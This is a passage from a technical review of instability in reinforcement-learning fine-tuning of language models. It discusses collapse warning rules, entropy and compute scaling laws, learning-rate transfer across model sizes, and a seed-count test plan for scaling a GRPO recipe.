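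Fixing the rule in advance makes this a better test than most of those in pretraining. However, three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, and one false alarm in 11 is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 36 percent. All three detected collapses were at 4 billion parameters. The calibration runs covered all three sizes, so the test doesn't show whether the thresholds would work at a size not used to set them. Several later collapses, including those in WebShop, could have provided further tests, but Wang didn't score them.

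How early the warning comes also depends on how the collapse is defined. Wang measured the warning time up to the start of a lasting stretch with success at or below 6.5 percent. In the main 4-billion-parameter run, success began to decline about 40 steps before it reached zero, so an engineer watching the success rate could also have noticed a problem. An early decline is hard to recognise, though, because the success checks during training are noisy, with a standard error of up to 8.8 points. The three signals may be clearer, but there is no direct comparison with an alarm based on success alone.

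*Long-MDR* (2026), about training research agents, uses a similar combination. It treats falling entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. The team then returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes with a lower learning rate and a bonus for higher entropy. Wang didn't test returning to an earlier checkpoint, so it isn't clear how much the warning would help. For this failure, leaving out the division from the start is simpler.

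Agents can also collapse without any prediction reward. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that GRPO often fails in agents that use tools over several turns, even when the only reward is for a verifiably correct result. If such an agent makes no predictions, the rule's second condition doesn't apply.

### The 8-billion-parameter runs

The rule doesn't cover the failure with the extra loss. In the 8-billion-parameter run with seed 0, the length of the attempts did not rise to the maximum, so the rule's third condition was never met. Wang reasonably treats this as a different kind of failure, outside the rule's scope, but a team training a new model doesn't know in advance which kind to expect.

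Dropping the third condition would probably cause more false alarms. The extra loss trains the model to make accurate predictions, so accuracy should also be high in healthy runs, and entropy can fall in them too. Response length may be a better signal, since it fell sharply in this run and in Yu's maths models. It would need testing on healthy runs first, because a model may also write less as it becomes more efficient.

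The other two seeds show how hard it would be to decide when to stop a run. With seed 42, success fell to zero at the same stage as with seed 0 and stayed there for three consecutive checks, but the run went on to complete 85 percent of the games. A rule that stopped runs after three zeros would have ended it before it recovered. With seed 96, the success rate gave no early warning, because at step 40 that run was ahead of all the others. Comparing entropy and response length in seeds 0 and 42 between steps 20 and 30 could show whether either measure distinguished the run that recovered from the one that did not.

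Until then, the only protection is to repeat the run. Wang recommends training two seeds before trusting the extra loss in a large model, and perhaps halving the loss's weight. Two seeds would catch a very unreliable recipe most of the time. But if one run in three locks, both seeds will look healthy 44 percent of the time.

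## Carrying fine-tuning results from small models to large ones

A fine-tuning test on a small model can suggest what score a larger model will reach and which learning rate will suit it. Researchers have decent evidence for both predictions, at least when the models are close in size. They have much less evidence that a recipe that trains a small model smoothly will also train a larger one smoothly, partly because they usually fit their curves to runs that didn't fail.

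### A law linking entropy to reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fine-tuned 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems. When nothing in the recipe propped up policy entropy $\mathcal{H}$, it fell towards zero, and the validation score $R$ rose along the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b,$$

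where $a$ and $b$ are fitted to each model and dataset. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$, for example, the score is 0.33 at an entropy of 1 and 0.49 at an entropy of 0.1. It can't exceed $b-a=0.5$, the score at zero entropy.

The mechanism explains why entropy falls while a model improves. For an output $o$ with probability $\pi(o)$ and an advantage $A(o)$ (how much better it scored than average), one update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the entropy by about

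$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\log \pi(o),\ \pi(o)\,A(o)\bigr).$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent and a wrong one 10 percent. Reinforcing the right answer might raise it to 95 percent, which lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20. If the less likely answer were right, reinforcing it would bring the two probabilities closer together and raise the entropy. A competent model favours right answers more often than not, so reinforcement usually lowers its entropy.

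To test the law as a forecast, Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 steps of training Qwen2.5 models, or 15 percent of the run, and used it to predict the next 200. The predicted final scores were off by an average of 0.5 percentage points for maths and 1.9 for coding. This was a fairly easy test, because the forecast mostly had to predict a plateau. Across all 11 models, about three quarters of the improvement came in the first twelfth of training.

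Across the Qwen2.5 family, the coefficients $a$ and $b$ also changed linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Cui and colleagues suggest using this trend to predict a larger model's final score without training it. But the trend describes models they had already trained, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction for a size left out of the fit.

### Where the entropy law breaks down

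Cui and colleagues say that their law isn't universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with other models or with training data that the current model didn't generate. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) later compared batches of 768 and 2,048 attempts in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Entropy was nearly the same at every step, yet the larger batch gave much better results on other tests. A single curve relating entropy to score can't fit both results, although their recipe differed from Cui and colleagues' in its loss function and much else.

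The law also implies that the best score comes at zero entropy. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, however, changing GRPO's limits on each update made entropy either collapse or explode, and scores were worse in both cases. The best results came from keeping entropy within a stable range. The law doesn't cover training with this kind of intervention, but many practical recipes include one.

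*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that overall entropy didn't consistently rank reasoning performance across six training objectives and two model sizes. Averaging may be part of the reason, because failed attempts kept a higher entropy per token than successful ones and the two can change separately. It is also unclear whether entropy affects performance or is only correlated with it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers improve results by preventing entropy collapse, while others do so by minimising entropy.

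The most serious problem for predicting instability is that the covariance formula applies to any reward, including one that has little to do with the task. A model can lose entropy because it is learning to collect the wrong reward. One of Yu Wang's locked 8-billion-parameter runs had almost no entropy left, so the law would predict a score close to the ceiling, but the run scored zero. Although the law doesn't cover the extra loss used in that run, the result shows that a forecast based on entropy can be highest for a run that has already failed.

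Controlling entropy doesn't remove the risk either. Cui and colleagues' method, Clip-Cov, excludes a few of the tokens that reduce entropy from each update, and raised scores in their tests. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which Clip-Cov gave an early lead, but the model's responses then became drastically shorter.

### An S-shaped curve for compute

Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, predict the score from compute instead of entropy. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) and fitted each run with

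$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_C$ is the average score on held-out maths problems after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the ceiling. The score reaches half of its total gain at compute $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

They fitted the curve to the first part of two long runs, then let the runs continue. Both runs followed the extrapolation closely. The last two columns below, calculated from the published coefficients, show how much of the total gain the curve had reached.

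| Model | Fitted up to | Continued to | Gain at end of fit | Gain at end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion parameters | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama-4 Scout, a mixture of experts | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

As with the entropy law, little remained to predict, but the choice of formula still mattered. A power law fitted to the same part of the 8-billion-parameter run gave a ceiling of 1.0, while the S-shaped curve gave 0.645, close to where the run levelled off.

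A good fit doesn't always show which formula will hold as training continues. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared an S-shaped curve with a curve that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute, and the two were almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When training continued, a model trained on maths followed the logarithmic curve, while a model trained on maths and code levelled off. Extrapolation was also less reliable on coding and planning tests than on maths.

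All these forecasts use the early part of a run to predict its later part at the same model size. Scout needed its own curve, with a ceiling of 0.71. Khatri and colleagues leave a scaling law that covers model size to future work.

The closest test of such a law comes from game-playing agents, which are far smaller and simpler than language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted good learning rates and batch sizes for ten times the compute used in the fit. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in one game and 63.5 in the other, while the best settings found by search scored 32.3 and 64.8. But in one game, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, so they left the smallest compute budget out of the fit. They argue against expecting a scaling law in every reinforcement-learning environment.

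### What happened to the unstable recipes

Khatri and colleagues report that their baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so they stopped the first comparisons at 3,500 to 4,000 and used longer runs only for changes that had proved stable. One GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000. This screening is a sensible way to find a good recipe, but the successful long-range forecasts therefore describe recipes already selected for stability.

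The breakdowns often came with truncation, where an attempt is cut off at the length limit. Truncated attempts reduce the effective batch size. With batches of 768, training typically destabilised once 10 to 15 percent of attempts were truncated. In stable runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate stayed below 5 percent for more than 90 percent of training. With batches of 2,048, the rate approached 7 percent and training remained stable, so a useful threshold probably depends on the batch size. Khatri and colleagues call high truncation a reliable warning sign, but they don't report how long before a breakdown it appeared or how often it was a false alarm.

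By this measure Scout looked safer than the 8-billion-parameter model, because its truncation rate stayed below 2 percent. It did worse with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that corrects for outdated attempts one answer at a time instead of one token at a time. Some GSPO runs diverged at both sizes. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the 8-billion-parameter runs, but Scout kept failing after repeated restarts. This suggests that larger models can fail to recover from instabilities that a restart fixes in smaller ones, but the evidence is limited because Scout is also a mixture-of-experts model and there are no failure counts.

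A safeguard can also look unnecessary on the smaller model. Computing the output logits in 32-bit arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under the final recipe, but it improved Scout's results. A team that simplified its recipe on the smaller model would have removed it.

### Which learning rates carry over

The learning rate for LoRA seems to transfer well from small models to large ones. O'Neill and colleagues found that using $10^{-3}$ for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters raised validation loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning each case separately. A rule fitted to Qwen3 models worked almost as well on Llama models as one fitted to Llama, and vice versa. For full fine-tuning, the best rate was near $3\times10^{-5}$, but their data can't show whether it falls with model size. The best rate for full fine-tuning also varied by about a factor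 of two with the number of training tokens per example.

In theory, the best LoRA learning rate should fall as models get wider. LoRA trains its small matrices in pairs, $A$ and $B$. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) calculate in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* that if $A$ starts with random values and $B$ at zero, as is common, the rate should be inversely proportional to the square root of the width. The width grows from 2,048 in the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 5,120 in the one with 32 billion, so the rate should fall by a factor of about 1.6. O'Neill and colleagues tested rates roughly three times apart, which makes such a small shift hard to see. The theory and their flat result may therefore both be right over this range, but the rates they imply would differ more for wider models.

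Chen and colleagues tested learning-rate transfer between adapters of different ranks, and from LoRA to full fine-tuning, but not between sizes of one model family. Their results show that the best learning rate can be equally predictable in two setups even if one diverges much closer to its best rate than the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, one LoRA setup diverged at rates only slightly above its best, while another tolerated larger increases. They also found reinforcement fine-tuning more sensitive to the learning rate than supervised fine-tuning, because a rate that was too low substantially reduced the final reward instead of only slowing progress.

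The best learning rate also depends on the LoRA variant. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that several variants reached similar scores after tuning, but one of them, LoRA-GA, needed a learning rate more than ten times lower than ordinary LoRA. This ratio was fairly stable across models and tasks, so a team can use it as a starting point.

Another option is to tune the learning rate on the large model itself with little compute. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tunes the rate with LoRA on the last block only, then divides it by the square root of the number of blocks to get a rate for full fine-tuning. For a model with 16 blocks, that is a quarter of the tuned rate. This worked in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B. But it can't test stability, because it trains only one block and several pretraining studies link failures to depth.

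### Why smooth fits miss rare failures

Neither the entropy law nor the S-shaped curve can represent a collapse. Under the entropy law, the score can only rise as entropy falls, and the S-shaped curve rises with compute whenever its ceiling is above the starting score. If a run starts out healthy and later fails, fitting either one to the early part would produce a confident forecast of further improvement.

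The choice of which runs to fit also hides failures. O'Neill and colleagues excluded 38 of their 1,008 planned runs from their fits, all of them LoRA runs that failed at the highest learning rate. The exclusion makes sense for locating the best learning rate, and they report the failures separately, but the fitted rule doesn't show how far above that rate training breaks down.

An average can hide failures even when no runs are excluded beforehand. Zheng and colleagues summarised repeated runs by the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and so gives a steadier estimate of typical performance. With ten seeds, two complete failures would fall in the discarded lowest quarter and barely change the mean.

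### What a few smooth runs can rule out

Measuring a failure rate requires repeated runs. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ runs succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Zhang and colleagues' deepest model failed 15 percent of the time with 5 percent noise. A recipe with that failure rate would show no failures across three seeds 61 percent of the time.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ smooth runs. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is the value of $p$ for which that result would have a probability of only 5 percent:

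$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Smooth runs | Chance of missing a 15% failure rate | Chance of missing a 5% failure rate | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 61% | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 44% | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 4% | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | under 0.01% | 5% | 5% |

Khatri and colleagues ran their final recipe three times and found that the ceiling varied by no more than 0.015. Three runs are enough to estimate that variation roughly, but three smooth runs alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent. The true rate is probably much lower, because many closely related runs were also smooth, although counting those runs assumes that they carried the same risk.

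The limits in the table apply only to the model size tested. Twenty smooth runs at 4 billion parameters are not direct evidence about 8 billion, and the failure rate rose with size in the noisy-data experiments and perhaps in Wang's. A team could try to extrapolate the failure rate to larger models, but it can't fit a trend if every small model has zero failures, which is a good reason to raise the learning rate until some runs fail.

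### A test plan for moving up in size

The plan below is for a team that has a GRPO recipe working at 4 billion parameters and wants to use it at 32 billion, with an 8-billion-parameter model as an intermediate step. Nobody has tested the whole plan. The last column shows which steps are supported by evidence and which are inference.

| Step | Runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Define failure, alarms and the stopping rule in advance | None | Evidence from one small test, Wang's |
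| Train the 4-billion model at the intended settings | 10 seeds | Evidence that the seed can decide whether a run fails |
| Raise its learning rate to 3 and 10 times the intended value | 3 seeds each | Evidence in pretraining, inference for reinforcement learning |
| Train the 8-billion model at the intended rate and at 3 times that rate | 5 and 3 seeds | Inference |
| Log truncation, response length, entropy and success | Every run | Evidence from single studies, with few or no false-alarm counts |
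| Train the 32-billion model under the stopping rule | 2 seeds | Inference |

The definition of failure should include any run that needed a restart. Otherwise the team will count only the runs that survived, which is the problem with the published fits.

The runs at raised learning rates show how far the intended rate is below the rate at which training fails, and how quickly that margin shrinks as models grow. Suppose the 4-billion-parameter model first fails at 10 times the intended rate and the 8-billion-parameter model at 3 times, so the limit falls about threefold when model size doubles. If that continued for two more doublings, the limit at 32 billion parameters would be about a third of the intended rate, and the team should lower the rate before starting. This is a rough estimate from two widely spaced points. It uses the same reasoning as Wortsman and colleagues' forecast, which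 nobody seems to have tested in reinforcement fine-tuning.

A higher learning rate may not expose a failure caused by the reward. If the recipe has an extra loss, the team should also raise its weight. Raising the weight of a small side reward is less useful, because GRPO's normalisation cancels most of the change. Harder tasks are a better test, as in Yu's maths experiments, because they produce more groups in which every attempt fails. The team should therefore log the share of these groups, although nobody has tested it as a warning signal.

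Pretraining results give some indirect support for using an intermediate size. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that a learning rate tuned on a 58-million-parameter model was slightly worse than the best rate at 483 million, which suggests that tuning on too small a model is a mistake. The GSPO restarts are more relevant to stability than this result, which concerns the best learning rate, but they come from only two models.

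The team could pause a run when more than 10 percent of attempts are truncated at two checks in a row, and stop it when success has been zero at six checks in a row. With Wang's checks every five steps, the second condition would have let the 8-billion-parameter run that recovered after three zeros continue. At step 45 of 150, it would have stopped the run that never recovered. The threshold of six is based on those two runs, so they can't confirm that it works for others. The truncation limit comes from batches of 768 and may need adjusting for other batch sizes. After a stop, the team should restart once from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began. If the run fails again, Scout's experience suggests changing the recipe instead of retrying.

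The team should train both 32-billion-parameter seeds to the end if it can, even though stopping the weaker one early would save compute. Early scores don't reliably predict final results, since one of Wang's runs led all the others before it locked.

If compute is proportional to parameter count, the runs at 4 and 8 billion parameters use as much as four runs at 32 billion. Four smooth runs at 32 billion would put an upper bound of 53 percent on the failure rate at that size, and no number of smaller runs can provide such a bound. When the target needs only eight times as much compute as the small model, the team may therefore do better to keep the raised-rate tests at 4 billion parameters and use most of the remaining compute for extra seeds at the target size. The full plan makes more sense for a bigger jump. If the target needed 100 times as much compute as the small model and the intermediate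 size ten times as much, all the preliminary runs together would use about as much as one target run, and one smooth target run would still be compatible with a failure rate of 95 percent.
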